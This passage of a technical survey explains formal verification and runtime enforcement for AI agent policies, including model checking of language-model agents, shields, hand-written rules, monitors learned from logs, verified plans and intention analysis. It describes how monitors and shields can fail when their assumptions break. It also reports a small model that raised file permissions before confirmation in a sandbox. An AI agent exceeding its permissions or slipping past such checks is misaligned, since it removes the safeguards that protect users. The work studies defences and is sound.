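Probabilistic computation tree logic, or PCTL, attaches a probability threshold to a statement about runs. The requirement that at most one case in a thousand ends with a wrong payment is

$$P_{\le 0.001}(F\, W),$$

where $F$ again means "eventually". The agent with the retrying parser violates it, since its probability is 0.0029. Once the checker has computed this number, it can decide the requirement for any threshold.

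The operator "until" expresses conditions on the way to an outcome. The formula $\neg C \text{ until } (R \lor W)$ holds on runs that reach a payment without passing through C, so the rule against paying unconfirmed customers becomes

$$P_{\le 0}(\neg C \text{ until } (R \lor W)).$$

The same agent breaks the rule in $0.0525 / 0.9055 \approx 5.8\%$ of cases. In nineteen out of twenty of these, the money goes to the right account by luck, so a shop that checked only for wrong payments would find one in twenty of the violations.

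Other formulas limit the number of steps. "Check until answered, then pay" reaches R within three steps with probability 0.99, because three steps allow two checks and a payment.

Some requirements concern behavior that goes on forever. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes an office robot that must keep returning to two offices, never enter the conference room while it is busy, and visit the break room at least once. It expresses these requirements in linear temporal logic, a notation for describing single runs. To check the requirement about the offices, software translates it into a three-state automaton that records how much of the current round the robot has completed. The checker then explores pairs of a model state and an automaton state. Adding a counter of unanswered checks to U works the same way, and both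 methods multiply the number of possible states by the number of values the automaton or counter can take.

A checker can also leave the controller out and compute the highest or lowest probability that any policy could achieve. In the refund model, the highest probability of reaching W is 0.05, which a policy achieves by paying at once. If the payment software refused every request from U, that probability would be 0 for any controller. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes systems that take this approach and treat the language model as a component that might choose anything. Their states include the agent's memory and earlier tool calls, and their labels mark facts such as "authenticated" or "budget exceeded". The result still holds after the language model is updated, but the checker has to explore every state that any policy could reach. *Formally Verifying and Explaining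 Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) points out that this becomes infeasible in larger environments, whereas the induced chain of one policy may still be small enough to check.

### Language models under a model checker

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, applied the algorithm to five small open models. They turned each state into a prompt describing the task and the current situation, with no history, and used a parser to read an action from the reply. They fixed the random seeds so that the same prompt always produced the same reply. The agents were therefore memoryless policies, and Storm could compute exact probabilities for them.

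There were three tasks. In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses a slippery four-by-four grid to fetch a frisbee without falling through a hole. It moves in the intended direction a third of the time and otherwise slips to one side or the other. In Taxi, a car must not run out of fuel, and in Stock Market, a trader must not go bankrupt. The last row of the table is for a network trained by reinforcement learning.

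| Controller | Taxi runs out of fuel | Agent falls in the water | Trader goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | no result in 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained network | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

On Frozen Lake, Mistral 7B appears to beat even the trained network, but its agent never reaches the frisbee. It passes because the property mentions only the water. Its chain has only four states and ten transitions, which fits an agent that never leaves the top row. The cells are numbered from 0 to 15, row by row, with the start at 0, holes at 5, 7, 11 and 12, and the frisbee at 15. An agent can stay out of the water forever only in the four cells of the top row, and only by choosing "up" in each. The edge of the grid blocks the upward move, and slips carry the agent left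 or right along the row. This gives two possible moves from each corner and three from each middle cell, for the total of ten.

In this model, no policy can reach the frisbee without some risk of falling in the water. From cell 0, every move except "up" may lead down to cell 4, and from there every policy has some chance of ending in a hole. The other cells of the top row lie above a hole or above cell 6, which has a hole on either side. The best policy reaches the frisbee with probability 0.822 and falls in with probability 0.178, so the trained network's 0.18 chance of falling in is about as good as a useful policy can get. Mistral's policy would have failed a requirement of the form $P_{\ge 0.8}(F\,\text{frisbee})$.

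The same caution applies to the taxi results. Gemma 3 4B never ran out of fuel, but its chain has 11 states with one successor each, so the car eventually repeats a fixed loop. The trained network's chain has 252 states. The language models were prompted only to avoid running out of fuel, with no mention of passengers.

Querying the language model took most of the time. DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, which generates a long chain of reasoning before its answer, took more than four hours for the 17 states of Frozen Lake, while the other four models took at most 14 seconds.

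### Newer models

All five language models date from 2024 or 2025 and run on an ordinary computer. In *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, Gross and Spieker (2026) questioned more recent open models about seven environments, including Frozen Lake and Stock Market. They asked, for example, which action is best in a state or whether a state is a dead end, and graded the answers against Storm's results. Qwen3.5 got 85% right and Gemma 4 31B got 70%, compared with 51% for random answers.

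As Gross and Spieker note, a model that identifies the best action in a state may still fail to reach the goal when it acts as the policy. One reason is that an action can count as best without making progress. If the refund agent may also wait in C, "wait" and "pay" both keep the probability of success at 1, so an agent that always waits chooses a best action at every step but never pays.

Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, gave two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, a different job. They received a formal description of the environment and wrote the weights of a small neural network, number by number, without any training. This is possible because simple neurons can encode rules exactly. With $\text{relu}(z) = \max(0, z)$ and a whole number $n$, the expression

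$$\text{relu}(n - 2) - \text{relu}(n - 3)$$

is 1 if $n \ge 3$ and 0 otherwise. Two neurons could therefore tell a refund network that three checks have gone unanswered.

In all 18 runs on three tasks, the first usable network achieved the best possible probability of success. This was 0.822 on Frozen Lake and 1 on the other two tasks, a taxi with two passengers to deliver (8,560 states) and a stock market (14,551 states). Unlike in the 2025 experiment, the language models planned in advance with the full description instead of answering state by state. The results show that newer models can write good controllers for tasks of this kind. Like the verified rule lists of Arya and colleagues, the networks no longer change after the check.

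Checking the taxi networks still mattered. When Gross added a third passenger, four of the six networks completed all three jobs with probability 1, and the other two with probability 0. Those two failed only after the second delivery, and the original property did not cover anything beyond that point.

In another test, the taxi also had to avoid carrying a passenger while it had fewer than four units of fuel. One network chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of the states but met the requirement with probability 1, because its mistakes were in states it never reached. Gross then showed the language model a list of those mistakes. The revised network chose an optimal action in 98.4% of the states but met the requirement with probability 0. Accuracy counts all states equally, but a single wrong action on the taxi's route can make every run fail. After one round of feedback from the model checker,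 the language model wrote a network that once again met the requirement.

### Checking one decision over a region of inputs

No program can query a network in every state if the network takes continuous inputs, such as a distance and a speed. Step-wise verification checks only a single decision, by determining whether any input in a region $X$ leads to an output in a set $Y$ of unsafe outputs. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a robot with an obstacle straight ahead. $X$ contains all the sensor readings the robot might get in that situation, allowing for noise, and $Y$ contains the outputs that make it drive forward.

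Computing the exact set of outputs $f(X)$ is usually too hard, so verifiers compute a larger set $\hat f(X)$ that is sure to contain it. There are three cases:

- If $\hat f(X) \cap Y = \varnothing$, no input in the region leads to an unsafe output, and the decision is safe.
- If $\hat f(X) \subseteq Y$, every input in the region leads to an unsafe output.
- If $\hat f(X)$ lies partly inside $Y$, the question is still open.

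Under Marzari and colleagues' formal definition, a verifier reports a violation exactly when $\hat f(X) \subseteq Y$. That condition proves a violation, but it can fail when a network is unsafe on only a few inputs, so a verifier must not certify safety just because the condition fails.

A network with two neurons shows how the bounds work. Suppose it decides on unconfirmed refunds and its input $x$ is the amount in thousands of dollars, from 0 to 1. Let $y$ be the score for paying minus the score for the best other action:

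$$y = \text{relu}(x) - \text{relu}(x - 0.2) - 0.8.$$

The agent pays if $y \ge 0$. The first neuron lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.8, so $y$ is at most $1 - 0 - 0.8 = 0.2$. This bound is above 0, so it doesn't rule out that the agent pays. But the bound is too loose, because the first neuron equals 1 only at $x = 1$ and the second equals 0 only when $x$ is at most 0.2, so the two values can't occur together.

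Splitting the region solves this. For $x$ between 0 and 0.5, the first neuron is at most 0.5, so $y \le -0.3$. For $x$ between 0.5 and 1, the second neuron is at least 0.3, so $y \le 1 - 0.3 - 0.8 = -0.1$. Both halves are safe, so the network never pays an unconfirmed refund of up to 1,000 dollars. This method, called branch and bound, computes a bound, splits the region wherever the bound is inconclusive, and repeats.

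The number of pieces can grow exponentially, and the problem is NP-hard for networks of such neurons. Modern tools keep it down with tighter bounds that track how neurons depend on the same input. They may also split on whether a neuron is active. One such tool, α,β-CROWN, won the competition that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe. A correct answer earned 10 points there and an incorrect one cost 150. The benchmark networks show the range of sizes that researchers work on:

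| Network | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 |
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| VGGNet16, image classifier | 138 million | 150,000 |

The largest network may not be the hardest to verify, because some of its questions let only one pixel change. Transformers, the networks behind language models, are harder because their arithmetic is more complicated. The two in the competition had two or three layers, and their designers simplified them to make verification feasible. Mistral 7B has about 90,000 times as many parameters. It is also unclear what region to verify for a language model, since a customer can phrase the same reply in many ways that aren't numerically close to one another.

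To repair a network, an engineer needs to know which inputs are unsafe, not just whether any are. Marzari and colleagues report that, for one aircraft network, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map the unsafe inputs, while a sampling method found 90.5% of them in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%.

### From safe steps to safe runs

A controller can make an acceptable choice at every step and still cause an accident. Suppose a car must never accelerate within 5 meters of an obstacle, and a verifier proves that its network obeys this rule. If the car is moving at 10 meters per second when it is 5 meters away, and can brake at 5 meters per second squared, it needs $10^2 / (2 \times 5) = 10$ meters to stop. It hits the obstacle without breaking the rule, because the rule doesn't limit how fast the car can approach.

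Closed-loop reachability analyzes the network and its environment together. It starts with a set of possible initial states and computes a set containing every state the system could be in after one step, then after two, and so on. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the controller is safe for the number of steps computed.

Errors in the bounds accumulate. Suppose a controller always moves a system at position $x$ by $-0.5x$, halving its distance from zero. If $x$ starts between −1 and 1, the move is between −0.5 and 0.5. A method that doesn't track how the move depends on the position gives a bound of −1.5 to 1.5 for the next position. After ten steps, its bound on the distance from zero is about 58, while the true distance is below 0.001. Better methods track this dependence or split the sets, but this takes time, and the bounds generally still loosen as the runs get longer.

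*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends this approach to networks that choose actions at random. The method divides the states into regions, bounds the probability of each action in each region, and follows the regions for a fixed number of steps to produce a range of probabilities. For example, if we know only that a refund agent pays from U with probability between 0.04 and 0.06, otherwise checks, and pays once it gets an answer, then the probability of a wrong payment is between 0.22% and 0.33%.

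Controllers with memory add another difficulty. Marzari and colleagues explain that the verifier has to consider every memory value that a real history could produce, and nobody has a practical way to describe that set exactly. If the verifier uses a larger set instead, it may report failures that can't occur, because the set includes memories that no history produces.

### Predicate abstraction

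Neural policies for planning problems are hard to verify because the states, though discrete, are often far too numerous to list, and even one of the network's decisions is hard to analyze. Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, group all the states that agree on a few yes-or-no statements, called predicates. One group has an arrow to another if, in at least one of the first group's states, the network picks an action that leads to the second. A solver for logical and arithmetic constraints decides whether such a state exists. If no path of arrows leads from the start to an unsafe group, the policy is safe.

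Suppose a refund network takes as input the number $n$ of unanswered checks, and the shop forbids more than five. The single predicate "$n > 5$" divides the states into a safe group and an unsafe group. A method that ignored the network would draw an arrow from the safe group to the unsafe one, because an agent with $n = 5$ could check again. If the network always escalates when $n \geq 3$, the solver finds no safe state from which the network's action leads to an unsafe one, so the arrow is left out and the proof is complete.

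Now suppose that the network escalates at $n = 3$ but would check at $n = 5$, a situation that never arose in training. The arrow returns, although no real case reaches $n = 5$. Vinzent and colleagues call such a path spurious. Adding the predicate "$n > 3$" removes the path, because the agent would have to check at $n = 3$, instead of escalating, to get from the group with $n \le 3$ to the group with $n = 4$ or 5.

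In the original method, people had to supply the predicates. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) lists this as a limitation, along with the need for a formal model of the task and access to the network's weights. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023), in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, then automated this step. When their software finds a spurious path, it derives new predicates that rule the path out. In their experiments, this was the only approach that proved any policies safe. Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, extended the method to actions with random outcomes, so it can now compute upper and lower bounds on the probability of reaching an unsafe state. They also encoded the same problems for standard probabilistic model checkers,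 which could not handle them effectively.

### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate proves safety for runs of any length without following them. It is a function $B$ of the state with three properties:

- $B(s) \le 0$ in every initial state.
- $B(s) > 0$ in every unsafe state.
- If $B(s) \le 0$, then $B$ is still at most 0 after the controller's next action.

By induction, $B$ never rises above 0, so the system never enters an unsafe state. For the car, let $d$ be the distance to the obstacle and $v$ the speed, and define

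$$B = \frac{v^2}{2 \times 5} - d,$$

which is the stopping distance minus the distance available. At 10 meters per second and 30 meters away, $B = 10 - 30 = -20$. While the car brakes fully, both terms shrink by the same amount and $B$ stays constant. A controller that brakes fully as soon as $B$ reaches 0 therefore never hits the obstacle.

A certificate of this kind doesn't show that the controller achieves anything. For example, a parked car has one, and so does Mistral's policy on Frozen Lake, with $B = 0$ on the top row and $B = 1$ everywhere else. To prove progress, engineers use Lyapunov functions, which must decrease along every run until the system settles in the intended state.

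For complicated systems, nobody can write down a suitable function, so researchers train a second neural network to serve as one. They then have to verify, again with branch and bound, that this network has the required properties throughout a region of states. Such networks in the 2025 competition were tiny. One benchmark, for a simulated drone, had 275 parameters and six inputs, and it used a small network trained to approximate the real equations of the drone's physics.

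### Statistical checking

Instead of analyzing the controller, one can run it many times and count the failures. If $n$ independent runs produce no failure, one can conclude with 95% confidence that the probability of failure is below $p$, provided that

$$(1 - p)^n \le 0.05.$$

For $p = 0.001$ this takes 2,995 runs. The number doesn't depend on how many states there are or how large the network is, so the method works for language models of any size. $T$ doesn't need to be known either, as long as there is a simulator or a safe way to run the real system.

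Random testing can miss rare failures. The refund agent with the retrying parser pays the wrong account in 0.29% of cases, so 300 test cases have a 42% chance of including no wrong payments. Each tenfold reduction in $p$ requires ten times as many runs. Manganaris and colleagues also describe falsification, which deliberately searches for a run that fails. It may find bugs much faster than random testing, but an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that there are none.

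A Markov chain estimated from an agent's recorded runs can also replace the model of the environment. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes ProbGuard, which estimates such a chain and uses statistical bounds on the estimates to warn of likely violations. The chain reflects how the agent and its customers behaved when the runs were recorded.

### Guarantees and assumptions

| Method | What it can establish | What it requires |
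|---|---|---|
| Induced Markov chain | The probability of a property, apart from small numerical errors | A full model; few enough reachable states; action probabilities, or fixed answers |
| Step-wise verification | No unsafe action for any input in a region | The network's weights; a formal description of the region and the unsafe actions |
| Closed-loop reachability | No unsafe state within a fixed number of steps | The weights; equations or bounds for the environment |
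| Predicate abstraction | No unsafe state on any run, or bounds on its probability | The weights; a formal model; predicates that separate safe from unsafe runs |
| Barrier certificate | No unsafe state on any run | Equations for the environment; a proof that the function has the three properties |
| Statistical checking | A limit on the probability of failure, at a stated confidence | Many independent runs, drawn from the same mix of cases as in deployment |

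Only step-wise verification and tests on the real system don't need a model of the environment. The results of the other methods hold only to the extent that the model is accurate. Checking the induced chain is practical for a language-model agent with a short list of possible states. With a long transcript or free-form replies, statistical checking is usually the only method in the table that applies to the unmodified agent.

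### Plans that branch on beliefs

If an agent acts on its beliefs, the checker has to track the true state and the belief together. This is easy when the agent stores its belief in a few memory values. In the Tiger problem, where the best policy opens a door once one side leads by two, the chain's states are pairs of the tiger's position and the current lead. Let $x_d$ be the probability of opening the right door when the correct side leads by $d$. Then

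$$x_0 = 0.85\,x_1 + 0.15\,x_{-1}, \qquad x_1 = 0.85 + 0.15\,x_0, \qquad x_{-1} = 0.85\,x_0,$$

and the solution is $x_0 \approx 0.97$. The agent meets the tiger in about 3% of games.

An agent can have infinitely many beliefs, and some of them may be wrong. *On the Verification of Belief Programs* (Liu and Lakemeyer, 2022) describes a robot looking for coffee along a line. The robot starts at position 0 but believes it may be at 0 or 1, and the coffee is at 2. Each attempt to move one unit succeeds half the time. The robot is programmed to sense for coffee while it is too unsure of its position, and to move on when it is sure enough. After each move, it stops if it is certain that it has reached the coffee. At position 1 the sensor gives a false signal 10% of the time, but the robot believes the sensor is perfect.

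The first move takes the robot to position 1 with probability 0.5. The robot then senses, and gets the false signal with probability 0.1. So in 5% of runs the robot is certain after these two actions that it has reached the coffee, although it is one unit short. It then moves again, because the program tests whether to stop only after a move. On these runs, the property "within two actions, the robot believes that it has reached the coffee" holds, but "within two actions, the robot reaches the coffee" does not. A specification for such a program has to state whether it is about the robot's belief or its actual position.

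Liu and Lakemeyer give a logic that can express both kinds of property. They also prove that, outside restricted cases, no algorithm can decide whether a belief program satisfies such properties, and they identify one case in which an algorithm can. For other programs, an analyst can limit the beliefs to a finite set, as in the Tiger problem, or use statistical checking instead.

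## What are specifications used for once an agent is running?

A proof before deployment covers only the controller that the checker examined, and few people can check a large language-model agent that way. The shop can still use its specification during a run, either to test each action before it takes effect or to estimate how likely the run is to end badly. In a related use, Arya and colleagues' manager picks a verified rule list before each run. After an accident, an investigator can compare the agent's policy with the other policies it could have followed and judge whether the agent worked towards the outcome.

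### Shields

A shield is a program that sits between an agent and its environment and allows only actions after which the agent can still stay safe. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a shield from a safety specification and a coarse model of the environment that lists the possible outcomes of each action but not their probabilities. They treat the problem as a game in which the environment picks any outcome the model permits, and the agent wins if it never enters an unsafe state.

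Let $B$ be the set of unsafe states. The computation starts with all the other states and repeatedly discards those that offer no safe way on:

$$V_0 = S \setminus B, \qquad V_{i+1} = \{\, s \in V_i : \text{some action in } s \text{ leads only to states in } V_i \,\}.$$

Once the set stops shrinking, it is the winning region $V$. In each state of $V$, the shield allows exactly the actions whose possible next states all lie in $V$. Software enforces this permissive strategy on whatever controller is running.

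For the refund agent, let W (the wrong account) be the only unsafe state, and let finished cases remain in their final states. Then $V$ contains U, C, R and E. The shield allows checking and escalating in U, and paying and escalating in C. It blocks paying in U because that may lead to W.

Here the shield only has to look one step ahead. But suppose the shop forbids a fourth check and its support desk refuses any case with three unanswered checks. After the third unanswered check, the agent can only check again, which the shop forbids, or pay, which may reach the wrong account. That state is therefore removed from $V$, although nothing has gone wrong yet. Because the third check could lead to that state, the shield blocks it, leaving escalation as the only choice after two unanswered checks. A filter that blocked only actions that could lead directly to a forbidden state would allow the third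 check, and one case in a thousand would then have no safe action left.

In an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, the water in a tank must stay below 100 liters. The tank's valve lets in up to 2 liters per second and must keep any new setting for three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 liters, because the agent could not close it in time.

The guarantee doesn't depend on how the agent chooses its actions, so it survives a model update. It does depend on the following assumptions:

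- The environment model includes everything that can really happen.
- The shield knows the current state.
- Every action passes through the shield.

If customers' software assistants start confirming wrong account details, for example, the shield will still allow payment from C. In the construction of Alshiekh and colleagues, the agent wins the game once the environment does something outside the model, so the shield's guarantee no longer holds from then on. In return, the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if some environment that fits the model could make that action lead to a violation.

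A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses, or replace an unsafe choice afterwards. If the shield replaces unsafe choices, the agent may never learn to avoid them, so the shield has to stay in place after training. For language-model agents, the shield in *MENTOR* (2026) can either return a verdict and advice as text with the tool's output, or change the probabilities of the next tokens while the model writes a tool call. Both methods need a second language model to work out from free text which facts hold, and if that model makes an error, the shield gets the wrong state.

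A shield's effect on how many tasks an agent finishes depends on what the agent does after a block. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) describes a shield built from the logs of a scripted agent and then applied to live language models in a file-system sandbox. Without the shield, the share of unsafe runs ranged from 0% to 84.7% across models. The shield raised the success rate of one model with 3 billion parameters from 3.3% to 38.7%. That model tended to raise its file permissions before getting confirmation, and when the shield blocked that step and prompted it again, it got the confirmation. Under the strictest setting, a smaller model always tried a forbidden step first, so every run halted safely without finishing the task.

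### Hand-written rules on single actions

A shield needs a model of the environment, and many developers have none. They can write rules by hand instead. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, provide a small language for this, in which each rule has a triggering event, conditions to check and a response. Their opening example makes an agent ask the user before it transfers money to anyone outside the family. The refund agent's version would be:

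```
rule @confirm_before_paying
trigger Pay
check !account_confirmed
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The response can also be to stop, carry out a fixed action, or have the language model reconsider. A rule triggered by an action depends only on the current state and the proposed action. That is enough to stop payments from U, where the dangerous step is the payment itself. Such a rule could also block the third check in the support-desk example, but someone would first have to notice the trap and write the rule, whereas the shield's algorithm finds such traps by itself.

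In tests, Wang and colleagues' rules stopped over 90% of unsafe code executions, prevented traffic violations in all eight driving scenarios, and eliminated a simulated household robot's hazardous actions in ten categories of risk. The robot's success on harmless tasks fell only from 58.62% to 54.26%. However, people wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test sets, so the results show how well the rules stop hazards their writers had in mind. Rules written by OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, caught 87.26% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios.

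### Warnings from recorded runs

A rule that is triggered by the dangerous action may fire too late. For example, a car about to hit something has no good action left to switch to. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) is meant to warn earlier by learning how an agent's runs usually continue.

Their monitor describes each moment of a run by a few yes-or-no facts, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". Each combination of answers is one abstract state. From recorded runs, the software counts how often state $i$ led to state $j$ and estimates

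$$\hat P(j \mid i) = \frac{n_{ij} + 1}{n_i + k_i},$$

where $n_{ij}$ is that count, $n_i$ is the number of moves out of $i$, and $k_i$ is the number of next states that a domain expert considers possible. Adding 1 keeps a possible move from getting probability zero just because nobody has recorded it. The PRISM model checker then computes the probability that a run will stay safe from each state. If this falls below a threshold $\theta$, the monitor warns or intervenes.

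Suppose the shop's logs contain 18 cases with three silences, and the agent paid in 11 of them and escalated in 7. If an unconfirmed payment counts as unsafe, the estimated probability of an unsafe payment is $(11 + 1)/(18 + 2) = 0.6$, so the probability of staying safe is 0.4. With $\theta = 0.5$, the monitor warns as soon as the third message goes unanswered, before the agent has proposed a payment. It does not warn after two silences, because if the agent always checks again at that point, and pays only customers who answer, the probability of staying safe is $0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.94$.

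A shield's model covers what any agent could do, while this chain records what one particular agent tends to do. If the shop changes the language model, the chain needs new data but the shield remains valid.

In tests with the Apollo driving system, which uses neural networks and hand-written code but no language model, the monitor warned before the violation in all seven scenarios. At $\theta = 0.3$ it raised no false alarms on safe runs, and its longest warning came 15.84 seconds ahead. Three of the seven warnings came less than a second ahead, which may be too late to help. Stricter thresholds gave up to 38.66 seconds of warning, but the false-alarm rate was 75% at $\theta = 0.5$ and 100% at $\theta = 0.7$, where a warning no longer distinguished unsafe runs from safe ones.

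In the other domain, a simulated household, the agent used GPT-4o mini, also a 2024 model. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues compared stopping the agent when a warning was raised with adding the warning to its prompt and letting it continue.

| Response to a warning | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop, $\theta = 0.3$ | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop, $\theta = 0.5$ | 21.35% | 41.14% |
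| Stop, $\theta = 0.7$ | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop, $\theta = 0.9$ | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Add warning to prompt, $\theta = 0.9$ | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Adding the warning to the prompt was safer and more productive than stopping at $\theta = 0.5$. The strictest stopping rule left far fewer unsafe runs, but it also prevented most of the work.

The method also has a statistical guarantee. If $p$ is the true probability of staying safe and $\hat p$ is the estimate, then with enough recorded runs

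$$\Pr(|\hat p - p| \le \varepsilon) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence takes between 185 and 1,016 runs for the driving models, and a stronger form of the guarantee takes at least 530 for the household models. The experiments used 30 runs per model, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the results above. It would also cover only the error from having too few runs. If the abstract states omit something that matters, more data won't help. For example, a refund monitor that grouped all unconfirmed cases together would give the same estimate after one silence as after three, however many logs it had.

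*Toward Safe LLM Agents* rates the certainty of the claim about early driving warnings as "Very Low", its lowest grade. The survey defines this grade to mean that larger studies would probably find a substantially different figure.

### Blocked actions and finished tasks

The survey gives the same grade to a finding known as the verifier tax, from *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026). The study simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. It ran 165 tasks three times each with two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, and three agent designs. In the simplest design, the model called tools directly. In the other two, the same model also acted as a planner and a verifier, which could reject a proposed step before it took effect. Only one of these verifiers received the company's rules. After three rejections in a row, the last proposal went through anyway, but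 this happened in only 28 of 1,980 runs.

A task counted as a safe success if it ended in the right state and the agent broke no procedural rule. The table compares the simplest design with the verifier that had the rules.

| Model and domain | Success, no verifier | Safe success, no verifier | Success, verifier | Safe success, verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
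| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

In the shop tasks, the verifiers for GPT-OSS-20B intercepted 94.1% of the tool calls that broke a rule, yet almost no task ended in safe success. Safe success is judged over the whole task rather than for each proposed call, so a single missed violation rules it out, however many others the verifier caught.

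Safe success was close to zero without a verifier, and adding one didn't lower it in any of the four settings. The table therefore doesn't support the survey's listing of the result as a claim that enforcement reduces safe success, or the common description that blocking ruined the tasks. The verifiers clearly increased token use, to 2.0 to 2.8 times as much, but they didn't repair the agents' plans. In the shop tasks, no run succeeded after a rejection on safety grounds, though for GPT-OSS-20B with the company's rules there were only three such runs.

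The survey gives a low grade because there is only one study, on one benchmark in a narrow domain, and nobody has replicated it. The models are also small, and each had to judge its own proposals.

Other experiments found that enforcement can help agents complete their tasks. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that short Python checks on tool arguments and database records raised task success because they blocked errors that would have corrupted the records beyond repair. The survey describes Agent-C, a system that makes the model generate a permitted tool call in place of a forbidden one. With GPT-5, compliance rose from 83.7% to 100% and task success from 66.1% to 70.6%.

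A block rules out some of the agent's next actions but doesn't identify which of the remaining ones leads to the goal. "Never pay from U" is therefore a weaker specification than the three-check plan, since an agent can obey it by escalating everyone. Some requirements also can't be expressed as blocks. If the refund agent must send a receipt after every payment, an agent that pays and then does nothing violates the requirement without taking a forbidden action.

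*Soteria* (He, Desai et al., 2026) has the language model write a contingent plan for the whole task before it calls any tool. The plan is a graph whose branches depend on tool results. The program verifier Dafny checks that every call meets its tool's requirements, that some branch is always open, and that every complete path obeys the company's policies, including policies that require a later step. If a check fails, the model gets the error and revises the plan. During the run, a monitor blocks calls that would break a policy. The agent sees the plan's remaining steps but may depart from them as long as the monitor allows the call.

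They ran four models on 207 tasks from newer versions of the airline and shop tests and a set of long office tasks. The figures below are for safe successes with Claude Opus 4.6.

| Method | Airline | Shop | Office tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 52.0% | 46.5% | 11.6% |
| AgentSpec rules | 56.0% | 37.7% | 9.3% |
| Verified plan and monitor | 88.0% | 90.4% | 18.6% |

The agent without enforcement did far better here than the small models in Sah and colleagues' study, which is another reason not to generalize from those models' near-zero rates. The AgentSpec rules did lower safe success in the shop, so enforcement may reduce performance in some settings.

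No run broke a policy with the verified plan and monitor, but the monitor enforced the same formulas that defined a violation, and He and colleagues corrected some of those formulas while auditing the results. The rise in completed tasks is better evidence for planning ahead. However, they added the monitor last when testing the system's parts and never tested it alone, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from the plan. With GPT-5.4 mini on the airline tasks, verified plans alone left 12 violations and 50% safe success, and adding the monitor brought these to zero and 60%. The method also cost more on the airline tasks, about 80 cents per task with Opus 4.6 against 32 cents without enforcement, because the agent wrote a new plan at each turn of the conversation.

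### Judging a policy after the fact

When an agent has caused harm, an investigator may want to know whether its policy worked towards the harm or caused it by accident. Agents with explicit intentions, such as BDI agents, store the answer in their code, but trained networks don't. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) compares the network's policy with the best and worst policies for causing the harm.

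Let $P_\pi(s)$ be the probability that the agent's policy reaches the outcome from state $s$, and let $P_{\max}(s)$ and $P_{\min}(s)$ be the highest and lowest probabilities that any policy in a comparison set could achieve. A model checker computes all three. The two measures are

$$\rho(s) = \frac{P_\pi(s) - P_{\min}(s)}{P_{\max}(s) - P_{\min}(s)}, \qquad \sigma(s) = P_{\max}(s) - P_{\min}(s).$$

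The intention-quotient $\rho$ is 1 if the agent did everything it could to reach the outcome and 0 if it did everything it could to avoid it. The scope of agency $\sigma$ measures how much the agent's choices mattered. For a whole run, the method averages $\sigma$ over the states and averages $\rho$ weighted by $\sigma$, so states where the agent had more influence count for more. In their case study, Cano Córdoba and colleagues draw a conclusion only if $\sigma$ is at least 0.5, and then treat $\rho \ge 0.75$ as evidence of intentional behavior and $\rho \le 0.25$ as evidence against it.

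Suppose a refund agent always pays at once, and the outcome in question is a payment to the wrong account. From U, the probability of this outcome is highest, at 0.05, if the agent pays at once, and lowest, at 0, if it escalates. So $\rho = 1$ but $\sigma = 0.05$. The agent's policy made a wrong payment as likely as possible, but no policy could have made it likely, so the method reaches no verdict.

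The investigator then varies the circumstances. Suppose that in some cases the file carries a warning, and 80% of such files list the wrong account. If the agent still pays at once, $\rho = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.8$, which counts as evidence that it works towards wrong payments. If it checks these customers first and pays only those who answer, $\rho = 0$. But an agent that overlooks the warning would get the same score as one that wants the money to go to the wrong account. Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Because the method doesn't measure what the agent believed, they claim only incomplete evidence of intention.

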